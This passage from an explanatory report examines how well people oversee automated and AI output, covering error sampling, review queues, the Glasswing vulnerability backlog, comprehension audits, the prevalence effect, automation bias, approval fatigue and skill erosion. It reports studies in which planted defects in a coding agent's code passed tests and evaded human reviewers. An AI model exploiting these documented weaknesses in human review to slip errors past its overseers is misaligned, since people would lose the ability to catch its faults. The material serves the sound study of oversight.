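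The count of caught errors can also mislead, because it depends on the reviewers as well as the system. If the error rate tripled while tired reviewers' catch rate fell from 40% to 13%, they would still catch about 6 errors a day and the alarm would not go off. Planting known errors among the items they review and counting how many they find would reveal the drop in their catch rate. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, recommends testing reviewers this way.

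### What a clean record proves

If reviewers find no errors, that is reassuring, but the system may still be making some. If the true error rate is q, the chance that n checks all come out clean is (1 − q)^n, which falls to 5% when q is about 3/n. After n clean checks, the insurer can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/n, but it cannot claim a lower rate with the same confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

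If the team checks 1,600 claims in a full day and finds no errors, the error rate could still be as high as 0.19%, or 19 wrong decisions a day. To rule out a fault that affects 1 claim in 2,000, the whole team would have to check 6,000 claims without finding an error, which takes nearly four days. This assumes that reviewers recognise every error. If they recognise only 40%, they would have to check 15,000 claims without finding one, which takes more than nine days.

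The rule also assumes that checks are independent and that each has the same chance of finding an error, so clean checks, like a successful pilot, cannot rule out a fault that has not started yet.

### How long to spend on each output

Reviewers also have to decide how carefully to read. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, an independent researcher's paper on the time that AI saves, treats checking as a search. The model builds on the work of B. O. Koopman, who developed a theory of searching for the US Navy in the 1940s. If someone looks steadily for an error that is there, the chance of having found it after V minutes is

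1 − e^(−V/κ)

where κ is the average time needed to find it. With κ at five minutes, the reader finds 63% of errors in five minutes, 86% in ten and 95% in fifteen. Each extra minute therefore finds less than the one before.

An error that the reader finds takes R minutes to repair, and one that escapes costs somebody c minutes later. Checking pays as long as a minute of it saves more than a minute. It stops paying when the chance that the draft contains an error is below

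break-even error rate = κ / (c − R)

In Lijo's example, a repair takes 10 minutes and an escaped error wastes ten hours, or 600 minutes. The break-even error rate is 5 ÷ 590, or about 0.85%. The best checking time is κ × ln(error rate ÷ break-even rate), so people should check a model only if it is wrong more often than the break-even rate.

| Errors in the AI's drafts | Best checking time per draft | Errors that escape |
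|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 3% | 6.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | none | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | none | 0.1% |

Every minute of checking lowers the chance that an error is still in the draft. Once that chance reaches the break-even rate of 0.85%, another minute costs more than it saves, so a sensible reader stops. A better model's drafts start closer to this rate, so checking them takes less time but leaves the same chance of error. A better model lowers that chance only once its drafts start below the break-even rate and are no longer worth checking. To let fewer errors through, an organisation could make errors easier to find, for example by having the system show its sources. Halving κ would halve the break-even rate.

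By the rule of three, someone has to audit 352 drafts of the same kind of work and find no errors to be 95% confident that a model's error rate is below the break-even rate of 0.85%. A model with a true error rate of 0.8% is good enough to go unchecked, but it has only a 6% chance of passing this test. To have an 80% chance, it would need an error rate of about 0.06%, a thirteenth of the break-even rate.

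### Where the checking model fails

Lijo assumes that a draft contains at most one error that matters, that the search follows Koopman's curve, and that repairs are sound. Lijo also assumes that the worker knows the model's true error rate, counts the full loss from a missed error, and reads for a fixed time instead of stopping at the first mistake. The analysis leaves out false alarms.

The escape rate is sensitive to two of these assumptions. If the worker stops at the first mistake, 0.84% of drafts go out wrong when the model's error rate is 2%, and 0.60% when it is 30%, so slightly more errors get through with the better model. If the chance of finding an error follows a different curve, the escape rate changes gradually as the model improves. In both cases, a more accurate model still mostly saves time.

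Trusting a model too much does more damage than trusting it too little. If a model's true error rate is above about 8.5%, a worker who thinks it is ten times as accurate as it is saves about 12 minutes on each draft but lets ten times as many errors through, for a total loss of 33.5 minutes per draft. A worker who underestimates the model's accuracy by a factor of ten loses only about 7 minutes. Lijo tested two of the theoretical model's predictions on AI reviewers, so the results are not direct evidence about people.

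The worker may also not be the one who deals with an escaped error. Suppose a reviewer spends only 60 of the 600 minutes it takes, and another department spends the rest. The reviewer's break-even error rate is then 10%, so they will rationally accept unchecked output from a system that is wrong one time in eleven.

The model's most important gap for the insurer is that it includes only one benefit of checking, which is repairing the draft at hand. A catch rate of 40% in three minutes implies that κ is about 5.9 minutes. If a reviewer's time costs £30 an hour, a £200 mistake costs as much as 400 minutes of review. If a repair takes 12 minutes, checking breaks even at an error rate of about 1.5%. The insurer's error rate is 1%, so by this formula the reviewers should all stop checking. But they would then have no way to notice if the system's error rate went from 1% to 100%. When one fault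 can affect thousands of claims, reading a sample is more valuable for detecting the fault than for correcting individual claims.

### When checking becomes a bottleneck

Reviewers who read a sample after the event cannot fall behind, because they simply read a smaller share when volume rises. If claims have to wait for a person's approval, however, an overload produces a queue. Suppose a single specialist decides every claim that the insurer's system marks as doubtful, and needs 12 minutes on average. If claims arrive at random and the time they take varies widely, the average wait is

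u / (1 − u) × average review time

where u is utilisation, the share of the specialist's time that the incoming work fills.

| Utilisation | Average wait, in reviews | Average wait at 12 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 12 minutes |
| 80% | 4 | 48 minutes |
| 90% | 9 | 1 hour 48 minutes |
| 95% | 19 | 3 hours 48 minutes |
| 99% | 99 | 19 hours 48 minutes |

Above 100% of capacity, the backlog grows without end. The specialist can decide five claims an hour, so if 5.5 arrive, the backlog grows by four claims every working day. Leaving the specialist idle for a fifth of the day keeps the wait under an hour, though a manager may be tempted to fill that time with more work.

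Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, give a more general formula that multiplies the wait by (1 + v²)/2, where v is the standard deviation of review times divided by their average. If every review took exactly 12 minutes, v would be 0 and the waits in the table would halve. If most reviews are quick and a few are very long, the waits get longer.

AI can produce this second pattern. In one of their examples, people take an hour to do a task by hand. With AI, they spend half an hour reviewing a draft, but in 15% of drafts they miss an error that later causes more than two hours of extra work. AI cuts the average time per task to 51 minutes. Yet if a task arrives every two hours, their formula gives an average wait of 42 minutes with AI and 33 without. When the team is busier, the time AI saves on the average task matters more. With nine tasks every ten hours, the average wait is about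 three hours with AI and five without.

AI can also stop an overloaded team's backlog from growing, but only if review and rework together take less time than doing the job by hand, and if the team uses AI for enough of its tasks. With these figures, a team that receives 10% more work than it can do by hand would have to send at least 61% of its tasks through AI to keep up. The model treats the whole team as one reviewer, which is optimistic because in practice the work may be waiting for one senior person.

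Queues also change how people check. Bartolucci and Vivo show that a reviewer who wants to minimise total cost should skip more drafts when others are waiting. In one case, when risky drafts become more common, the queue lengthens and the reviewer's threshold for skipping a draft rises from an 11% chance of error to 33%, so scrutiny falls as the work gets riskier. This result is theoretical, but evidence from patent offices is consistent with it. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites a study in which promotions left patent examiners with fewer hours for each application. The examiners searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

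### AI finds software flaws faster than people can fix them

Project Glasswing provides public data on this bottleneck. Anthropic started it in April 2026 to let partner organisations use its Mythos model to find security flaws in important software. Anthropic also reports flaws in open-source software to the people who maintain it, who are often volunteers. Anthropic's (2026) public dashboard showed these totals on November 2.

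| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| AI models reported a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| Outside security firms reviewed it | 6,376 |
| The firms confirmed it as real | 6,009 |
| Anthropic or a firm reported it to the maintainers | 5,087 |
| The maintainers replied | 3,635 |
| The maintainers released a fix | 629 |

Human review is the "rate limiting step", according to the dashboard. The security firms had checked only 17% of the possible flaws, and more than 3,000 of the reports to maintainers went out without that check.

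The backlog of unfixed flaws has about tripled since the spring. On May 22, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) listed 1,596 reported flaws and 97 fixes. Over the next 164 days, maintainers received about 21 reports a day and fixed about three. The share of reported flaws they had fixed doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without a fix grew from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Some of this backlog will clear over time, as maintainers finish fixes and decide that some reports do not need one.

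Outside counts are less favorable. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports that Anthropic's ledger lists only 217 flaws as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to maintainers. Those figures come from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), which found that the number of possible flaws had risen by 11,813 since September 8, while the ledger had gained only 15 fixes. Duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670 over the same period, partly because others can find a flaw while it waits in a queue.

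KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains most of the disagreement. The count of 629 includes every fix that maintainers released, even if they never answered the report, while the count of 217 includes only entries marked "fixed". KIberblick adds that VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, and that the ledger leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft quietly fix in their own products. On either count, maintainers receive far more reports than they can handle.

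In October 2026 Anthropic began offering maintainers a scanner that sends them its findings without human review. This removes the bottleneck at Anthropic by moving the checking to the maintainers, and the amount of work depends on the reports. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) reports that, of 97 serious findings tested from an early version, one was invalid and 11 were duplicates. It also quotes an engineer from the OpenSSL encryption project, who said that a report with a working exploit can be verified "right away", which in Lijo's terms means the exploit makes κ very small.

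The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had a worse experience. Of the 34 Anthropic reports he had analysed by early November, 19 did not describe vulnerabilities and six were minor, Infosecurity Magazine reports. Since October 26, curl has accepted low- and medium-severity reports only in public, because of what the project called an "avalanche" of reports from all sources.

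KIberblick also runs a small AI search for flaws and checks every finding before reporting it. It says that maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 reports. The figure is the company's own and covers 15 projects, but it suggests that reporters may get a larger share of their reports fixed if they send only as many as people can check.

### Capping output at review capacity

Some researchers propose making that limit a rule. Naito, whose subject is patent offices, courts and scientific journals, writes the condition for proper review as

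V × L ≤ C

where V is the number of outputs, L the time a proper review takes and C the reviewers' available time. If V × L grows by a constant percentage each year while C grows by a constant amount, the work must eventually exceed capacity. Hiring only postpones this. If the work grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers buys 2.6 years.

Naito proposes that institutions that anyone can submit work to cap the hours their reviewers spend, say at 100 a week. Each institution uses its own records to find the daily workload at which reviewers start to make more mistakes, sets the cap below that level, and then uses seeded errors to check that the cap still works. Long or complicated submissions wait longer, as do those from people who send a great many. The system estimates the burden by counting pages, claims or references, because judging the content would use up the time the cap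 is meant to protect.

The cap guarantees that nobody has to rush, but if submissions keep growing, so does the backlog, and the institution has to ration access openly. Naito argues that this is better than letting review quality collapse unnoticed. People will resist, though. In 2007 the US patent office adopted a limit on the number of claims in an application, then withdrew it in 2009 after a court challenge. In simulations with assumed growth rates, Naito's design delays overload by a median of three years more than hiring and training do. But in most of them, that advantage disappears if the design's effect on the workload fades within about six years, as it might if applicants learned to get around the rules.

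For AI agents inside a company, the cap is simpler, because the company controls how fast they work. Reid and colleagues suggest setting a workload threshold for each reviewer and slowing or pausing the agents when it is exceeded. Agents that write code can wait, but an insurer cannot control how many claims for burst pipes it receives, so a cap there would limit how many claims the system may decide without a person.

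A strict cap would undo most of the automation, because at 12 minutes a claim the ten reviewers can approve only 4% of the total. The insurer could instead require approval for only the 500 largest claims, at nine minutes each. That leaves the reviewers 300 minutes to check a random sample of 100 other claims at three minutes each. Their chance of catching a fault that affects 1 in 2,000 of the smaller claims then falls from 27% a day to 2%, and they take 50 working days on average to catch it. Careful approval of the largest claims protects against single expensive mistakes, but leaves reviewers little time to find a widespread one.

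### Auditing what staff understand

All this arithmetic assumes that the people checking know what a correct output looks like. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, propose testing this directly. They focus on the companies that build the most advanced AI, where AI already writes most new code, but the method could apply to any organisation that approves work it did not do itself.

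An independent auditor picks a piece of work, such as a change to how a model is trained, and studies it without telling the team responsible. The auditor then calls the team to a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, with too little notice for them to learn the material beforehand. The team has to explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail, without AI writing their answers. Together they must be able to answer on every important point, though no one person has to know everything. If an expert on an important system leaves, the team has about two months to rebuild that knowledge.

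The auditor gives a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the company must pause any release that depends on the work until the team can show that it understands the work. Repeated failures suspend the whole unit's right to release and force it to withdraw earlier releases. Bodkin and colleagues insist that a failure must not count against anyone in a performance review, since staff who fear punishment would have a reason to hide what they do not know.

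The number of audits follows from the same sampling arithmetic as before.

| Share of work that staff do not understand | Audits for a 90% chance of finding a case | Audits for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 9 | 17 |

Seventeen audits a quarter would almost certainly expose a team that no longer understood 25% of its work. But if all 17 went well, the team could still fail to understand up to about 16% of it. These figures assume that auditors pick work at random and that failures are independent, whereas gaps in understanding probably cluster around particular people and systems.

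Bodkin and colleagues found that in leading open-source AI projects, people write fewer review comments per line of code as output grows. This supports their worry about declining attention, but it doesn't show whether audits would help. Passing an audit shows only that someone can explain the system when asked. A reviewer with three minutes per claim may understand the rules perfectly and still miss an error.

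## How well do people catch mistakes in automated output?

The 40% catch rate used so far for the insurer's reviewers is close to what two experiments found in 2026. People supervising a coding agent found and fixed 39% of its silent defects, and people with teaching experience caught 44% of the false scores that researchers had planted in an AI's ratings of teaching videos. The insurer's reviewers may well do worse, because people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Errors were common in both experiments, but only one in a hundred of the insurer's claims is wrong.

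### Three reasons people miss errors

People who watch for a long time notice less, a decline that psychologists call the vigilance decrement. It was first noticed in Second World War radar operators, who detected fewer aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes. The psychologist Norman Mackworth then had Royal Air Force observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report whenever it jumped two positions instead of one. Their performance dropped after half an hour, and Mackworth recommended limiting such shifts to 30 minutes. Airport baggage screeners must still take a break every 20 to 30 minutes, according to *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024).

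People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, and tiredness does not cause this prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked volunteers to look for tools among pictures of other objects. They missed 7% of the tools when half the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

Automation bias is the tendency to trust an answer because it comes from a machine. In an early experiment, a false automated alert told pilots to shut off an engine, and all of them did. In interviews, the same pilots insisted that they would never shut down an engine because of such an alert and would reduce its power to idle instead. Psychologists distinguish between the mistake of following a machine's bad advice and that of overlooking a problem because the machine raised no alarm. An insurance reviewer could make the first mistake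 by approving a payment the system wrongly suggested, or the second by skimming a claim because the system had not marked it as doubtful.

| Effect | When people miss more errors | How the insurer could test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Vigilance decrement | After a long time on the task | Slip the same wrong decision in early and late in a session |
| Prevalence effect | When errors are rare | Put the same wrong decision in a batch with many errors and in a batch with few |
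| Automation bias | When a machine has already given an answer | Show the same claim with and without the system's decision |

A reviewer who reads a fluent decision late in the afternoon, from a system that is right 99% of the time, has to deal with fatigue, rare errors and a persuasive answer. A break may relieve the fatigue, but it will not change the other two.

### Rare errors

People could miss errors more often when errors are rare because they become worse at recognizing them or because they demand more evidence before reporting one. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, separated these explanations by pooling 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became more reluctant to report one, by an average of 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell a target from a non-target did not change significantly.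 The smallest studies reported the largest shifts, so the true average is probably lower, but nearly every study found a shift in the same direction.

People also stop looking sooner when they expect to find nothing. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) offers another explanation for why people miss rare targets. The study tested 60 people and concluded that most misses happen when attention drifts. That would call for different remedies than if reviewers missed errors because they required too much evidence.

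People therefore miss a larger share of errors when a system makes fewer of them. At the miss rates Wolfe and colleagues found, reviewers of 1,000 outputs would miss 35 errors if 500 outputs were wrong and three if 10 were wrong. The second system makes 50 times fewer errors, but only about 12 times fewer get past reviewers. It is still safer, but by less than its accuracy suggests.

People may miss very rare errors even more often. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players searching for illegal items in a game spotted 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The insurer's misdirected payments, at 1 claim in 2,000, are in the rarest group. If its reviewers spotted them as seldom as the players did, their daily chance of catching one would fall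 from 27% to 19%, and the average wait for a catch would rise from just under four working days to about five.

Adding reviewers can make this worse, depending on how the organisation combines their opinions. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed experiments in which students judged whether pictures of white blood cells showed a blast, a cancerous cell. When 10% of the cells were blasts, the average student missed 51% of them, and a majority vote of seven students missed even more. The arithmetic is simplest with three voters. If each has a chance c of being right, the majority is right with probability

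c³ + 3c²(1 − c)

If three reviewers each have a 70% chance of catching an error, and their misses are independent, a majority vote catches 78% of errors, so voting helps. If each has a 49% chance, the vote catches slightly less than 49%, so voting hurts, and it hurts more as the group grows. If any one of the three could stop a payment instead, 13% of errors would escape at that 49% rate, assuming independent misses. Independence is unlikely because all the reviewers know that errors are rare. Each reviewer's false alarms would also stop a payment.

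Nearly all of this evidence concerns pictures. Deciding whether a refusal letter is based on a misreading of a policy also takes reasoning, so applying these figures to claims is an extrapolation.

### Supervising a coding agent

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of people overseeing an AI agent. Its 36 participants, aged 19 to 35 and mostly intermediate Python programmers, built six small functions with a coding agent. The agent wrote correct code in two tasks, code with a silent defect that passed the automatic tests in two others, and code that visibly failed the tests in the remaining two. Participants had to pass the tests before submitting, but the instructions warned that the tests covered only basic functionality. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

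Participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable outcome. In 79% of their failures, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. After three tasks, they saw how their solutions had performed. They then resolved 51% of the silent defects, up from 28%, but those who missed one remained about as confident as before.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of that difference is time spent repairing the defect, so it does not prove that slower checking finds more defects. Heart rate and eye movements did not reliably show who was paying attention. Participants who caught a defect spent a larger share of their time not typing, presumably because they were reading or thinking.

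In 65 of the 71 cases, the participant did some check beyond the compulsory test. Whether they caught the defect depended on whether that check could have exposed it.

| How far the participant got | Cases |
|---|---|
| All silent-defect tasks | 71 |
| Did at least one extra check | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
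| Recognised what the evidence meant | 30 |
| Fixed the defect this way | 26 |

Two more people fixed the defect by other means. In one task, the agent had to add up a member's charges, and its code ignored refunds. Neither rerunning the supplied example nor asking the agent in general terms to check its work would reveal this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal it, because the balance should then be zero. In five cases, the participant did not notice the error even though a result on the screen proved the code wrong.

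Advanced programmers resolved 57% of the silent defects and beginners 17%, which is one reason to worry about staff losing their skills over time. Frequent users of AI agents did no better than people who rarely used them.

Participants seemed to become more alert for a short time after a visible failure. They resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came immediately after one, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the lower figure, and one more success would have doubled it. The tasks also differed greatly in difficulty, with participants resolving 8% of the defects in one and 75% in another. Across all silent defects, the rates before and after a visible failure were almost the same, at 39% and 40%. If the brief effect is real, a system that rarely fails visibly will seldom prompt its reviewers to look harder.

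The functions were short, the defects were deliberate, and nobody's job depended on the result. A professional working on a familiar system would know more and have more at stake, but would also have far more code to read.

### Forming an opinion first

The other 2026 experiment had people make their own judgments before they saw the machine's. Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, recruited 12 people with teaching experience from universities in Taiwan. Each scored 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. In a second round, they saw an AI's scores and reasons, said how far they agreed and could change their own scores. The researchers had altered some of the AI's scores by at least two points, leaving 26 planted errors that a viewer could verify from the video. They told the raters to "verify, don't copy" but did not say that they had altered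 any scores.

The raters disagreed with 44% of the planted wrong scores and with 10% of the scores that the AI had got right. They caught 29% of the errors that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off. An insurer should therefore expect its reviewers to notice a tenfold overpayment more often than a 20% one.

After seeing a planted error in the AI's scoring, the raters changed their own score only 21% of the time. Dong and colleagues take this as a sign that people notice problems without acting on them, but a rater who had already given a sound score had no reason to change it. Scoring the videos first seems to have protected the final ratings even when the raters missed the AI's mistake.

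That protection takes extra work, because every rater did the whole job by hand before seeing the AI's output. The AI's output could also help raters correct their own mistakes. On one biology video, the AI correctly flagged that the narrator had placed DNA replication in the wrong phase of cell division, an error all 12 raters had missed. The raters' average error fell from 0.87 points to 0.73 after they saw the AI's genuine scores, although some of that could come from practice, since no group rated the videos twice without AI.

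These results may overstate how well people catch mistakes in general. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews research showing that people who see the machine's answer first are more likely to agree with it. On the other hand, judging teaching is subjective, and the raters did not agree closely with one another to begin with, so some errors would have been hard for anyone to identify.

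### Do professionals do better?

One participant in the coding study said the tasks felt low-stakes and did not seem worth much effort. People may check more carefully when a patient's life or their own career depends on it. Breast screening is the best test of this, because the work is routine, the stakes are high and researchers can often establish later who had cancer.

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues studied tiredness in 360 experts who read the scans of more than a million women screened in England. Most of the experts could read for over two hours without a break of 20 minutes or more, and the share of cancers they found did not fall. They also got faster, taking 74 seconds per woman at the start of a session and 55 seconds by the 200th woman. The share of women they recalled for further tests dropped from 4.7% to 3.2%, mostly because they recalled fewer women who did not have cancer.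 The two experts who read each batch started at opposite ends, which let the researchers check that the order of the cases did not explain these results.

Before that study, only four had measured the vigilance decrement in real work. The wartime radar study found a decrement, but a study of 16 radar operators handling live air traffic did not. Baggage screeners who could work for up to an hour and choose their own breaks did as well as screeners who stopped after 20 minutes. In Norway, the share of cancers that radiologists found fell by about 5% over the first 100 cases, while their false alarms fell by 19%.

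The English experts could also take a break whenever they felt tired, which would hide any decline that a fixed quota might have caused. The finding supports letting reviewers set their own pace, but it is little evidence of how well they would catch mistakes at an insurer that expects each of them to review 160 claims a day.

Professionals at work also seem to miss more problems when problems are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) spent nine months adding 50 scans that showed cancer and 50 that did not to the normal work of 14 radiologists at a US hospital. The radiologists had between 5 and 30 years of experience, and none reported recognising an inserted case. They missed 30% of the cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a single session, knowing it was a study, and missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed during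 normal work were found by all six.

The settings also differed in that one was a clinic and the other an experiment, but any other explanation would have to account for radiologists doing worse when they believed the patients were real. Caruso and colleagues likewise found no significant difference between professionals and novices in how strongly rarity affected them. Experience probably makes people better at the job without removing the effect of rarity.

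Professional searchers also miss targets. In one undercover operation, airport screeners missed more than 70% of mock weapons and explosives. *Why we still miss breast cancers* reports that nearly half of missed breast cancers are visible on earlier scans when someone looks again. Cancers are easier to spot in hindsight, so not all of these misses were careless.

There is much less evidence of this kind for claims handling and code review. Cases such as the bug in Anthropic's coding agent that passed several code reviews show that reviewers miss errors, but not how often. Breast screening also differs from checking AI output in two important ways. In England, two experts examine each scan independently, and they look at the scan itself, whereas a claims reviewer usually works alone and starts from the system's decision and its reasons. Automation bias therefore makes rare errors even harder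 for the claims reviewer to catch.

### What helps, and what only adds clicks

People seem to be affected most by what they learn about how common errors are. Epping and colleagues tested this on DiagnosUs, a website where people label medical images in competition for small prizes. The 290 participants looked for blasts among white blood cells. Two thirds of the images came from a stream that was 20% blasts, and participants got no feedback on these. The other third had known answers, so participants learned at once whether they were right. Blasts made up 20% of these images for some participants and 50% for others. Some participants answered yes or no, and others estimated how likely the cell was to be a blast.

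People whose feedback matched the true rate of 20% missed about 35–40% of the blasts. Those whose feedback showed a balanced mix missed fewer but raised more false alarms, even though blasts were just as rare in the main stream. This fits a finding by Caruso and colleagues that feedback after every case strengthens the prevalence effect. When problems are rare, feedback mostly teaches people not to expect them.

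Asking for a probability also helped because it captured doubts that a yes-or-no answer hides. When the researchers combined nine people's yes-or-no answers in the unbalanced condition, the group missed 28% of the blasts. The probability estimates were too low. In one data set, about three quarters of the cells that groups rated at roughly 30–40% were blasts. The researchers used the known images to calculate how much to raise the estimates. After this correction, the group missed about 9% of the blasts and raised false alarms on about 3% of the healthy cells. Correcting only each person's own estimates made results worse, and individuals then missed about 60%.

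The correction is unusually practical because it doesn't require anyone to pay more attention. It does need several opinions on each case and a supply of cases with known answers. This field experiment didn't test rates below 20%, so it is unclear how well the method works at 1%. The correction also matters to organisations that train AI on reviewers' judgements, because models trained on the uncorrected yes-or-no labels still missed 24% of the blasts.

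Most attempts to make individuals more alert do little to improve detection. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts one team's tests of seven remedies. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also increased false alarms. In *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025) falsely told untrained volunteers that they were missing twice as many cancers as most people. The volunteers then missed fewer cancers but raised more false alarms. This method would also stop working once staff learned that the feedback was false.

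False alarms are expensive when errors are rare. If a remedy raises the insurer's catch rate from 40% to 60%, but also raises the share of correct claims that reviewers wrongly question from 3% to 10%, the reviewers catch about three more errors a day, which saves £640 at £200 per error. They also question 111 more correct claims a day. Each takes 12 minutes to resolve, which costs £665 in total at £30 an hour and takes up nearly three of the ten reviewers. The remedy therefore loses money on ordinary payments, though it makes sense for large ones.

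Evidence is mixed on whether a second checker helps. Kunar and colleagues list double reading among the methods that have reduced the prevalence effect, but in the account of the seven remedies, two people searching together did not help. Checking independently is probably better than checking together. Planted test errors can also serve as a control, but in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* they did not improve detection over having two people read each scan.

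Telling people why the task matters may be worth the small effort. In the experiments by Kunar and colleagues, volunteers who read about the medical importance of finding cancers missed fewer of them. Signing a pledge to do their best helped volunteers who were searching for letters but not those who were searching mammograms. A pledge may help only when people don't already take the task seriously. Deliberately slowing people down has not reduced the prevalence effect, so making them wait ten seconds before they can click a button is unlikely to help.

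Too many approval requests can do harm. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people who must repeatedly approve an agent's next step stop paying close attention to what they approve. They also report that experienced developers tend to treat code as correct once it passes its tests, as some participants in the coding study did. A checkbox confirming that someone has read the output has the same weakness, because a person can tick it without knowing anything about the output.

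Checks seem more useful when the reviewer has to provide something that could contradict the machine. In the coding study, that was an example chosen to expose a particular fault. At the insurer, a reviewer could read the customer's letter and give the date of the damage before seeing the system's decision. Nobody has tested that exact step on claims, but it takes perhaps half a minute, and a wrong date would stand out when the reviewer compared their answer with the decision.

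## What happens to the skills and staff needed to step in?

The insurer's ten reviewers used to decide claims themselves, so they know what a correct decision looks like. Now they only read decisions the system has made, and the people who replace them may never have decided a claim. This lack of experience could weaken both everyday checking and emergency response. In the experiment with the coding agent, advanced programmers resolved far more of the silent defects than beginners.

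### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), is the classic account of this problem. It concerns industrial plants and aircraft, where a computer runs the process and a person takes over if something goes wrong.

Designers often see operators as unreliable and try to remove them from the process. But they can automate only the tasks they know how to specify, so operators are left with the rest. The remaining tasks can be an arbitrary mix that nobody planned as a job, and they usually include handling the situations that designers found hardest to foresee.

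Automation also takes away the practice that would prepare someone for those situations. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. People lose this skill when they stop using it, so an expert who has spent years watching a machine may handle the controls like a beginner. The expert will also have to take over when something has already gone wrong and the job demands more skill than usual.

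Knowledge fades too, because people most easily remember what they use often. Bainbridge argued that operators learn how a process behaves only by controlling it and seeing the results, and that classroom teaching is no substitute without practice. The operators who monitored the automated plants of the early 1980s had once run them by hand. Bainbridge warned that these systems were "riding on their skills", and that later generations of operators could not be expected to have those skills.

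Even a skilled person needs time to catch up with what is happening. Operators who ran plants by hand came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over suddenly does not have that time. An automatic controller can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the fault becomes too large.

A company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than people do, then asks a person to monitor its decisions. The person cannot follow each one at the computer's speed and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If the company automated the work because human judgement was not good enough, the person has little basis for judging the results.

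Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training. The paper draws on other people's studies and reports no new measurements, so its claims are better read as predictions than as proof. Some of these predictions fit the insurer less well than a power station, because a claim can wait while a reviewer thinks, but those about practice and knowledge apply to both.

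### Accountants who relied on software for seven years

The most detailed test of these predictions in office work comes from an accounting firm in northern Europe with nearly 1,000 employees. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes what happened when the firm withdrew a program that its accountants had used since 2008.

The program calculated depreciation, the value that clients' buildings, machines and cars lose each year. This is complicated because the country's accounting and tax rules often give different amounts, and accountants have to track the difference for years. The program did all of this reliably, produced reports in the same format as the tax form and suggested answers to the tax agency's questions. One accountant recalled simply copying and pasting those answers.

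In 2015 managers replaced the program with a general accounting system to simplify the firm's IT. The new system had no functions for this task, so the accountants did much of the work in spreadsheets. Some months later, clients and the tax agency began asking about mismatches in the balance sheets. The accountants had not recorded the differences between accounting and tax depreciation, because the old program had done it automatically and they had not realised the step was necessary. The firm had to pay consultants from the old program's supplier to correct the accounts.

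The firm had tried to protect its knowledge by sending one accountant to outside training and having them teach the others. One colleague remembered often tuning out because the program already handled the rules. The trained accountant left soon after managers decided to drop the program.

The remaining accountants relearned the task by studying tax law, working through old cases and reconstructing the program's calculations. Managers made training compulsory this time. Skills were clearly improving by mid-2017, about two years after the change.

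Rinta-Kahila and colleagues held 25 interviews with 16 people, 13 of whom worked at the firm. They were studying automation in general and came across the loss of skills by chance. Nobody had tested the accountants before 2008, so the study relies on what people remembered years later. The errors in the accounts are stronger evidence, because outsiders found them. The errors show that the firm could no longer do the work, but not how much any one accountant had forgotten. The study covers only one firm, so it cannot establish how common the problem is.

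### Do doctors and pilots lose their skills?

Colonoscopy makes it easier to measure a skill before and after automation, because clinics already record what doctors find. The doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, while an AI system marks suspicious spots on the screen.

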